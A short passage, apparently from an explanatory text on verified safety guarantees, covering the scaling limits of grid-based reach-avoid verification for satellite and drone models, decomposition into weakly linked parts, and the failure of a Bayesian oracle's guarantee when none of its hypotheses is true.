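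The satellite and drone models fit this pattern on a small scale, with a finite model, a reach-avoid requirement and a bound that holds under stated assumptions. Their grids have at most six dimensions, whereas a 25-dimensional grid with only five cells per dimension would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ cells. If a system has weakly linked parts, like the rooms of the building, separating them avoids this growth. The Bayesian oracle described earlier replaces the single world model with many hypotheses, but its guarantee fails if none of them is true.
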